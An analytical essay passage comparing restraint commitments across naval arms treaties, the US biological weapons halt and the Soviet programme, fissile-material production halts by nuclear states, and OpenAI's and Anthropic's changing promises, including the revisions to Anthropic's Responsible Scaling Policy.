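Japan's rivals had a long warning because the treaty required advance notice of withdrawal and warships took years to build. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice. By then the United States had commissioned two new battleships, but Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor nine days earlier, mainly with carrier aircraft.

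### Whether restraint weakened the restrained

Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the best-known history of the American navy in the Second World War, thought that the United States should never have signed the treaties. He believed they left Guam and the Philippines defenceless, and that Americans died winning them back. After the war, many Japanese writers viewed the treaties more favourably, arguing that Japan had prospered under the limits and might have avoided disaster if its politicians had stood up to the admirals. Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had called the agreement "a treaty to restrict the other parties", according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. He meant that the United States could outbuild Japan by far more than five to three if it chose to.

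StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* projects the fleets that Britain, the United States and Japan would have had in 1926 if all three had completed their building programmes. Counting only capital ships finished since 1914, Britain would have had 28, the United States 27 and Japan 24. Japan would therefore have had almost 90 per cent as many modern capital ships as the United States, whereas the treaty limited it to 60 per cent of American tonnage. Japan probably could not have afforded to finish its programme, but Congress might not have paid for the American one either.

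Most of the American weakness Morison complained about came from decisions the treaty left to the United States. The country did not build up to its limits for most of the period, and the 1968 study argues that the gap with Japan might have been wider if Japan had been free to build. The ban on fortifications did constrain the United States, but if Hughes judged Congress correctly, the islands would have had few defences anyway. John Kuehn, another naval historian, even thinks the limits helped the American navy. Without forward bases or new battleships, its officers put more thought into carriers, long-range submarines and supplying a fleet at sea.

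The evidence that restraint left a country weaker is stronger for Britain. Its yards completed only 10,665 tons of warships in 1933. With no battleships to build, firms that made armour plate and large gun mountings had closed workshops and lost skilled workers. The Depression and Britain's own budget cuts had made the loss worse. When rearmament began, Britain had to buy some of its armour from Czechoslovakia, and it needed several years to restore its own capacity.

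According to Dingman, historians now generally agree that the treaties saved money and eased tensions in the 1920s. The United States began no battleships between 1921 and 1937, and neither Japan nor Britain began any between 1923 and 1936. For most of that time, these governments had little wish to build them. The limits were useful because they assured each government that its rivals were not building either. After Japan stopped wanting that assurance, the limits ended at the first opportunity.

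## Unilateral halts in biological weapons and in fissile material

The naval powers limited their fleets only because their rivals agreed to do the same, but states have also stopped making weapons without first requiring anyone to match them. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, and over the next two decades the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme ever known. By 2010 the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China had all stopped making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. No treaty required them to stop, and there is no clear evidence that any of them has started again.

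### Nixon's decision

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy the ones it had and would limit its research to defence. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, calls the move "highly unusual and unanticipated". The American military had spent more than 25 years learning to spread anthrax and other diseases. Three months later Nixon extended the ban to toxins, poisons that living things produce.

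Nixon said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A six-month review involving every relevant government agency had found that they gave the United States no compelling military advantage. They take days to work, and the wind can carry them the wrong way. The country's nuclear weapons could already deter an attack, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would respond with them if anyone used germs against it.

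The official reasons may have understated what biological weapons could do. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale, and American planners probably feared that poorer countries would adopt them as a cheap answer to nuclear weapons. On this view, Nixon was trying to mislead those countries into thinking that biological weapons were not worth the effort. He also had a political motive, since the United States was facing heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam. Whichever reason mattered most, the United States did not need the weapons it was giving up.

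The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted its production plants. Nixon's order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), renamed what remained of the program "The Biological Research Program". But destroying germs is a much weaker commitment than scrapping a battleship, because a government that keeps its cultures and experts can grow a new stock in months.

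It was also hard to confirm that all the stocks were gone. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that CIA scientists had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. The Soviet Union could not be sure that the US government had complied when Nixon himself could not.

### A treaty without inspectors

Earlier arms talks had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. Britain, which had already ended its own biological programme, proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons. Leitenberg writes that the Soviet Union opposed the proposal until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975.

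The convention forbids its members to develop, produce or keep biological agents, except for protective or other peaceful purposes. The exception is unavoidable because making or testing a vaccine requires the agent that causes the disease. But a laboratory preparing an attack may therefore hold the same bacteria and fermenters as one preparing a defence, and the convention provides no inspectors to tell them apart. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

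The United States risked little by accepting these terms, because it had already decided to give up the weapons regardless of what other states did. Since its halt was unconditional, it had little leverage to demand inspections in exchange.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, concludes that Soviet leaders decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a second, more advanced programme, which began in about 1972. Its scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons than natural ones. The Ferment project covered weapons against people, and the Ekology project covered weapons against animals and crops. Soviet leaders were therefore planning or starting the programme at about the time they agreed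 to the Biological Weapons Convention.

The Soviet Ministry of Defence had five microbiological facilities. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, nearly 50 other institutes and plants took part in the weapons programme under civilian cover. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which was officially a pharmaceutical organisation. Estimates of the total workforce reach 60,000 or more. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* (2002) describes the programme's capabilities as far beyond those of any other known programme.

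The West had an early clue in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. Anthrax does occur in livestock, and outsiders could not visit the plant, so they had no way to settle the matter.

The decisive evidence came from people inside the programme, including Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a formal protest. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, has published the notes a Soviet deputy foreign minister took. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports that Soviet leaders debated how to keep up the cover story and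 rebuffed the protests.

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russian president Boris Yeltsin ordered the programme to stop. In 1992 he admitted that it had violated the convention, which had then been in force for 17 years. The Soviet Union had been breaking the convention for about 14 years when Pasechnik defected. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the work was purely defensive. The military institutes remain closed to outsiders, and NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports considerable uncertainty about how much of the programme Russia has dismantled. The US State Department judged in 2022 that Russia still had an offensive programme.

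### Whether Moscow believed the halt

Nixon's promise was public and essentially true, but American intelligence agencies gave the Soviet Union reasons to doubt it. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the United States, passed Moscow false reports that the Americans were secretly continuing their biological weapons work. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, revealed the deception and asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". The deception's planners presumably hoped that the Soviet Union would waste money trying to keep up.

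The Soviet leadership stepped up its biological work in January 1973, around the time it received these reports. Zilinskas and Leitenberg spent more than a decade on a history of the programme and interviewed some of its former scientists. They judged that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax (quoted in Bangor Daily News, 2012). At a minimum, they thought, Soviet officials made more anthrax because they wrongly believed the United States was doing so too.

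The deception is a less convincing explanation for the programme as a whole. Zilinskas puts the original decision in 1971 or earlier and describes motives that had little to do with American actions. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind, and leading scientists found they could get money for genetic engineering by promising the military new weapons. No one can weigh these causes properly while Russia keeps the documents classified. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know why the leadership had made its decisions.

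The memories of people who worked in the programme have the same limitation. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat and left for the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. A tour of former American weapons sites in December 1991 changed his mind. That suggests an exchange of visits might have reassured some Soviet scientists 20 years earlier. But his account is weak evidence about the men who ordered the programme, and a leader who did believe Nixon could still have gone ahead in order to get a weapon that the United States no longer had.

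### The case for renouncing them anyway

The Soviet Union's cheating does not prove that the United States should have kept its biological weapons. If the 1969 review was right, they would have added almost nothing to a nuclear arsenal that could already destroy the Soviet Union. They also would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax. Vaccines, drugs and detectors might have, and Nixon's order allowed the United States to keep working on those.

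If the United States had kept its biological weapons, its production would also have drawn other countries' attention to them, and its research would have shown those countries how to make them. Once a treaty banned the weapons, the Soviet Union had to hide its programme, and Britain and the United States could cite the treaty when they protested in 1990.

Critics can reply that the United States was lucky. For nearly two decades it did not know how far the Soviet programme had advanced, so it could not design defences against strains it did not know about. If the Soviet Union had found a way to use these weapons without fear of nuclear retaliation, its long head start could have been disastrous. But an American stock of anthrax would have done little about either danger. More spending on defence and spying would have been a better remedy.

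On balance, Nixon seems to have been right to give up biological weapons, because doing so left the United States no worse off whether or not the Soviet Union followed. For the same reason, the United States was not going to resume its program if it found Soviet cheating, so the halt put no pressure on Moscow.

### Five halts in plutonium and uranium

Nuclear weapons need fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. One kind is highly enriched uranium (HEU), which enrichment plants make by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1 per cent to at least 20 per cent, and usually to over 90 per cent for weapons. The other is plutonium, which forms in nuclear reactor fuel. Reprocessing plants separate it chemically from the used fuel.

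The five oldest nuclear powers stopped making fissile material for weapons at different times. The dates and stocks in the table come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The table also includes a rough calculation of how many warheads each plutonium stock could supply, assuming 4 kilograms per warhead. That figure is an average implied by a published estimate for France, and other countries' designs may differ.

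| Country | HEU halt | Plutonium halt | Plutonium for weapons (tonnes) | Warheads that could supply | Warheads in stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1992 | 1988 | 38.4 | 9,600 | about 3,700 |
| Russia | 1988 | 2010 | 88 | 22,000 | about 4,400 |
| France | 1996 | 1992 | 6 | 1,500 | under 300 |
| Britain | 1962 | 1995 | 3.2 | 800 | about 225 |
| China | 1987 | 1991 | 2.9 | 725 | about 620 |

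Some of the halts began for reasons other than restraint. The United States shut its last plutonium production reactors in 1988 because they were unsafe, and President George H. W. Bush did not make the halt official policy until 1992. The United States had made no highly enriched uranium (HEU) for weapons since 1964, but it kept making HEU for naval reactors until 1992. Britain could stop enriching uranium early because it got HEU from the United States.

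France made the firmest commitment. It announced a definitive halt on 22 February 1996, according to the entry on France in *Countries*, a reference work by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts. It then began dismantling its military plants and later invited foreign diplomats to see the results. China has never officially announced a halt, and outsiders have worked out the dates from what they know about its plants.

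Russia promised in the 1990s not to put newly made plutonium into weapons, but three reactors kept producing plutonium because they also heated Siberian towns. A 1997 agreement allowed American inspectors to monitor the new material, which came to about 15 tonnes when the last reactor closed in April 2010. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) reports that the agreement is apparently still in force, but that it is doubtful that the United States still carries out inspections.

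Governments have tried to turn these separate decisions into a treaty. The United Nations General Assembly called for one in 1993, but the negotiating body in Geneva needs every member's consent, and Pakistan has blocked talks for much of the time since 2009. It objects that a ban on new production would lock in India's advantage in existing stocks.

### Why stopping was cheap

Nuclear states had built up enormous stocks by the time they stopped producing fissile material, and then their needs fell. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. Kristensen and Korda count 12,187 in January 2026, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. Plutonium and uranium can be recovered from each dismantled warhead. Russia had so much highly enriched uranium left over that it diluted 500 tonnes between 1993 and 2013 and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations.

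The material also lasts. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms, so a country that stops making it loses almost nothing by waiting. (AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a developer could not live off an old stock for nearly as long.)

On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said he had ordered an increase in France's arsenal and would stop publishing its size (Flatoff, 2026, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*). His armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, said soon afterwards that uranium and plutonium from warheads dismantled after the Cold War gave France a "fully sufficient stockpile" for the new ones. IPFM's *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials to produce new nuclear warheads* (2026) estimates that France has about five times as much of each material as its current warheads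 contain. France can therefore expand its arsenal considerably without breaking its promise to stop producing fissile material for weapons.

Vautrin made an exception for tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion in modern warheads. Half of any stock of tritium decays in about 12 years, so France has had to start a programme to make more, using a civilian power station at Civaux. France has resumed producing tritium but not fissile material, which it can store. This is strong evidence that stocks explain much of its restraint.

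The countries with little surplus fissile material have not stopped producing it. According to IPFM, India is producing plutonium for weapons, Pakistan is producing both plutonium and HEU, and Israel is probably producing plutonium. Kristensen and Korda list North Korea as still producing plutonium. India has about 0.73 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, enough for about 180 warheads at 4 kilograms each, which is roughly as many as it already has.

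### Plants too big to hide

Large-scale production was also hard to conceal. Cold War enrichment plants filled some of the largest buildings in the world and used as much electricity as several large power stations produce. Production reactors release heat that satellites can detect, and reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that spreads through the atmosphere. A government that restarted such plants on the old scale would have run a serious risk of discovery.

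The size of existing stocks is less certain. The estimate of Russia's HEU for weapons is 672 tonnes, give or take 120. That margin of error is nearly twice the combined military stocks of France, Britain and China. One study of a French enrichment plant suggests that France may have less than half as much HEU as the usual estimate. Rivals could tolerate this uncertainty partly because no plausible error would have changed the balance between countries that already had thousands of warheads.

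Modern centrifuge plants are smaller and use much less electricity, so they are easier to hide. North Korea revealed one at Yongbyon in 2010, and analysts believe it has at least one more. Enrichment work is measured in separative work units (SWU), and producing a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 200. The Yongbyon plant can probably do 8,000 to 16,000 SWU a year, enough for 40 to 80 kilograms, or perhaps two to five warheads if each uses as much as IPFM estimates for French ones. A plant of that size matters a great deal to South Korea, but Russia or the United States would have had little reason to care if the other had secretly run one.

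Large stocks therefore meant that states gave up little by restraining production and could also tolerate weak verification. A small secret plant would have added almost nothing to its owner's stock, and a plant large enough to matter would have been visible.

### Where the halts stand in 2026

None of the five has openly resumed production for weapons, but several related promises have weakened. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to eliminate 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium. Russia suspended its participation in 2016 and withdrew in October 2025 (IPFM, *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement*, 2025). In its 2016 decree, Russia still promised not to use the material in weapons. Kristensen and Korda think the withdrawal may have cancelled that promise for 25 tonnes of the plutonium.

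The United States ended its own programme for disposing of surplus plutonium in May 2025. It is negotiating with five companies that might turn nearly 20 tonnes into reactor fuel. That would make the plutonium harder to put back into weapons, but for now it remains in storage.

Some governments are also preparing to enrich uranium for naval fuel, which the halts never covered. In September 2025 the United States awarded a contract for a pilot plant whose planned products include HEU for naval reactors. In June 2026 Britain formally asked Urenco, a European enrichment company, to help restore a supply of reactor fuel for defence. Neither country has said it wants the uranium for weapons. But naval fuel could become a gap in the halts, much as cruisers did in the Washington treaty, because a plant that makes HEU for submarines could also make it for bombs.

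China is the most serious concern, because its arsenal is growing and it has the smallest plutonium reserve of the five. Its 2.9 tonnes would supply roughly 725 warheads at the French average, or between about 575 and 875 given the uncertainty in the estimate. China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, and the US Defense Department expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030, which would take about 4 tonnes at the same average. Unless China uses less plutonium in each warhead or relies more on HEU, it will soon need to produce more plutonium.

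China has also built two CFR-600 breeder reactors, which can produce weapon-grade plutonium in a layer of uranium around the core. In 2023 American intelligence officials expected the first to help China increase its stockpile as much as fourfold in 12 years, according to The Japan Times (2023). The report also quotes the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig, who thought it "entirely possible" that the programme was purely civilian. In New Paradigms Forum's *China's Quest for a Huge, Weapons-Usable Plutonium Stockpile*, two American policy experts from opposing parties warn that the two reactors could give China another 1,440 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 360 warheads.

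Russia's terms for supplying fuel are the main formal obstacle. IPFM holds that because the reactors use Russian fuel and technology, China is barred from using their plutonium for military purposes. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, counters that the agreement between the two countries mentions only the first reactor. The nuclear analyst Hui Zhang (2026) cites an industry source as saying that the second also runs on Russian fuel, but China may later switch to its own. China could reassure other countries by reporting its civilian plutonium again, which it has not done since its declaration for 2016.

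Zhang reports that the second reactor probably began trial operation in autumn 2026. Thermal images from October are consistent with this, but the two reactors share one cooling-water outlet, so the images cannot show which is running. Satellite pictures also show three large new Chinese enrichment plants, each with an estimated capacity of 1.5 to 2 million SWU a year. Zhang calculates that the first two will bring China's total capacity to about 14.4 million SWU a year, enough to fuel the 110 gigawatts of nuclear power it plans to have by 2030.

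That is a convincing civilian purpose, but the amounts involved are very large compared with military needs. If China reconfigured just one of the new plants to make weapon-grade uranium, it could produce 7.5 to 10 tonnes a year, more than half its present military stock of 14 tonnes. Satellites can find a plant of that size, but they cannot see how enriched the uranium inside it is. (Outsiders face the same problem with a data centre, and can lose track of AI chips far more easily than of a reactor.)

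### Cost or visibility

The Soviet Union stopped making highly enriched uranium (HEU) for weapons in 1988 while its scientists were still illegally developing biological weapons. The same government showed restraint in one field and cheated in the other, so the difference cannot simply be that some governments are more honest than others. But Moscow had far more HEU than it needed and could not easily have hidden a return to large-scale production, whereas it wanted new biological weapons and could develop them secretly in a pharmaceutical institute. Both the surplus and the difficulty of hiding production favoured the uranium halt, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

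Other cases offer some evidence that what a state gives up by halting matters more than whether outsiders can check the halt. The American biological halt was nearly as hard to check as the Soviet one, yet apart from the CIA's toxin it appears to have held, probably because the United States did not want the weapons. India and Pakistan have continued making plutonium even though outsiders know where their reactors are. But neither had promised to stop, so their example does not show whether being watched would help a country keep a promise that had come to require a large sacrifice.

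China may provide a better test because its halt is becoming harder to sustain, while its largest plants remain easy to see. If it continues to make no new weapons material as its arsenal outgrows its stock, the ease of halting will no longer explain its restraint. But because China never announced a halt, it could start again without breaking its word.

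## The early promises of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic made their first promises of restraint when they had far less money and computing power than they did later. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and in 2019 it capped its investors' returns. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. By March 2026 OpenAI had removed the cap, and Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise to pause.

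### OpenAI's charter and its cap on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory funded by donations. Its goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

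OpenAI promised a great deal in this clause, but it alone would decide when the clause applied, by judging whether a rival was safety-conscious and how likely the rival was to succeed. Developers keep much of their progress secret, so outsiders could not easily tell if OpenAI had ignored a rival that qualified. OpenAI would also have to act on the promise just when it had the most to lose by doing so, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott described. OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked the clause.

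In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, far more than donors would give. To attract investors without making profit its main aim, it capped their returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later rounds. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit.

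A cap of 100 times the original investment costs investors nothing for a long time. Suppose an early investor paid $10 million for 1 per cent of the company, and later share issues diluted that to 0.2 per cent. The investor would reach the $1 billion limit only when the company was worth $500 billion, a valuation OpenAI reached in October 2025.

By then, investors had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years, and in 2025 SoftBank attached a similar condition to a large part of a $40 billion round. OpenAI could therefore lose this funding if it kept its promise. Sam Altman, its chief executive, argued in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not with many strong companies competing.

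OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed it. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the board and received about 26 per cent of the shares. This stake gives it a share of any ordinary success, but it gave up its claim to most of the profits from an extraordinary one.

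### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

Anthropic's early statements about restraint were less formal than OpenAI's. In March 2023 it wrote that it generally did not publish research that would make AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it had held back the first version of its Claude model in 2022. Many people who followed the company came to believe that it would never release a model more capable than its competitors' best.

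In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Ruben Bloom, who says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier, and gave this as a reason to worry less about its joining the race. When Anthropic later released leading models, the response was that it had never promised not to. Mowshowitz concedes that it may never have strictly made that promise. But he says the company knew people believed it had, and were choosing jobs and deciding whether to support it on that basis, and he saw no sign that anyone corrected them.

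The written record favours Anthropic on the narrow question, since declining to publish research is a much smaller promise than declining to lead. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch. When it announced its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, Anthropic called work with frontier models essential to finding ways to reduce AI's risks. A rival would have been unwise to rely on what employees said in conversation when the company's public statements and fundraising plans suggested otherwise.

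### How the 2023 promise to pause worked

The Responsible Scaling Policy was much more specific. Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to the harm they could do, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its ability to build more capable models outran its ability to apply the safeguards.

Anthropic promised to test a model each time its "effective compute" had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level. A model that just avoided setting off the warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be at only two thirds of that level.

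If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training while it investigated. If the danger was real, the company would not resume training until it had defined the next level and put the required safeguards in place. If a model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it.

This promise met Schelling's demand for observable terms better than most in this history, though Anthropic ran the tests and interpreted the results itself. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part.

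The original exception let Anthropic loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Version 2.0, in October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not mention the wider exception in its summary of the most notable changes in that version.

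Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would pause training a new model if it was as capable as one that needed stronger security than the company had in place. In May 2025, version 2.2 dropped the requirement that this stronger security withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had put the revised security standard into effect.

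### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the most demanding safeguards into the second group. The members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appears in the table, own no shares in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

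| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training whenever safeguards fall behind | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Paying for a pause | Manage plans and finances to make one possible | No equivalent |
| Dangerous models at other companies | No excuse for Anthropic's own | Can help justify going ahead, if the board and the trust approve |
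| Future danger levels | Define each level before training models at the one below | Recommend that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety |
| Exceptions | Extreme emergency | None needed for measures that are only recommendations |
| Changing the policy | Board approval after consulting the trust | The same |

The third row shows the sharpest reversal. In 2023, to avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic had written that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

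Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. But it weakened a security requirement. At its highest threshold for automated AI research, the 2025 version required security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, and Anthropic changed this to a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", and the company publicly grades its own progress towards them. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company assesses the danger from all its public models and some that it uses only internally, and must explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead.

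Outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic may see nearly unredacted reports and publish criticisms that can embarrass the company, but they cannot stop it from training a model. Anthropic has to commission such a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk for themselves, and Anthropic decides whether each condition is met. At first, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

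### Promises that depend on competitors

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains what remains of the promise to pause. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Finally, it will make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that it could adopt at a similar cost, but will not necessarily delay to do so.

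None of this requires Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to race is strongest. One such competitor is enough to lift the requirement, even if all the others are careful. A rival also cannot make Anthropic stop just by stopping first, because the appendix's conditions depend on rivals' capabilities and safeguards, and pausing does not prove that a company's safeguards are good.

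Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default used to be strict safeguards, which it could loosen if rivals were careless, but is now looser safeguards, which it will tighten if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. Because developers know little about one another's unreleased models and safeguards, Anthropic will often have too little evidence to depart from its default.

Later versions changed details but did not restore the old promise. Since version 3.1 in April, the policy has said that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. Version 3.2 let the trust demand outside reviews and veto the choice of reviewers. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) let the company limit fully unredacted Risk Reports to as few as 200 employees. Before that, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see them.

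Version 3.4 also changed the definition of a highly capable model, on which the promises to delay depend. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the overall pace of AI progress. The second test is not met if AI only keeps progress at its usual speed when it would otherwise have fallen to half that speed. Anthropic's reason is that steady progress may well continue at the same speed instead of accelerating. That is plausible, but it means that AI could be doing a large share of the research before any promise to delay applied.

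### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused to improve its safeguards and the others did not, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

The argument is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a careless one. A four-month pause delays the most advanced models by four months and still leaves the careful developer two months ahead. In a ten-month pause, the careless developer catches up after six months and moves ahead in the last four. A pause shorter than the developer's lead can therefore help even if no other developer pauses. For this reason, Appendix A allows a delay to last only as long as the lead.

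These calculations assume that a pause does not change how fast the rival works. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, thinks it would. In his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he predicts that a lone pause would probably help rivals raise money and recruit. But rivals that learn from the leader's models might slow down if the leader stopped releasing them. Private shale producers and smaller airlines behaved as Karnofsky would expect, though the airlines filled only part of the gap.

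Karnofsky also argues that the old promise was harming safety work. Admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. He adds that Anthropic could not have achieved the required security against foreign governments in the time available without a pause that might last years.

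A pause might alert governments to the danger, but Karnofsky doubts that they would listen while the evidence was unclear. Anthropic had adopted stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He fears that pausing then would look like a false alarm.

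These are good reasons not to promise a pause under every condition, but they do not show that Anthropic should be the company that keeps going. That argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals and on its progress not pushing them to move faster. Any developer can believe the same about itself, and if they all do, none will stop.

### Whether the pause was ever a commitment

The critics mainly complain that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Mowshowitz also quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, dismissing a critic who had said it was unclear when the company would pause. Hubinger later said he had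 meant only that the policy's lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, and that a voluntary pause across the industry was never a core goal. But he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing unilaterally. Another employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that staff statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this deserved criticism.

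Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its promise but was right to say so before the promise came due. He rejects the defence that the old exception already covered the change. That exception let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer went first, but he argues that version 3.0 lets Anthropic be the first to cross a danger threshold. He now treats Anthropic's promises as statements of intent and thinks breaking this one will make future agreements between companies harder.

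Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first, especially to the loss of the pause commitment. They changed their minds partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company will not follow. They value the Risk Reports, but note that Anthropic still mostly judges itself. They suggest it could have made firmer promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will drop commitments without adding anything in return.

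The promise had some force while it lasted. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many departments to cooperate on making Claude harder to misuse, which he thinks would not otherwise have happened. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. But the friction came from inside the company, and nobody outside could block the change. Critics could punish Anthropic only by trusting it less. Mowshowitz sees that loss of trust as the only enforcement the promise had, while Karnofsky thinks it is partly harmful because it discourages companies from correcting their mistakes.

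### The money behind the promises

The stakes grew enormously while the two companies were making and revising these promises.

| Date | Promise or change | Money and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its charter | OpenAI relies on donations |
| March 2019 | OpenAI caps returns | Microsoft invests $1 billion four months later |
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards fall behind | Amazon agrees six days later to invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic to train on Amazon's chips |
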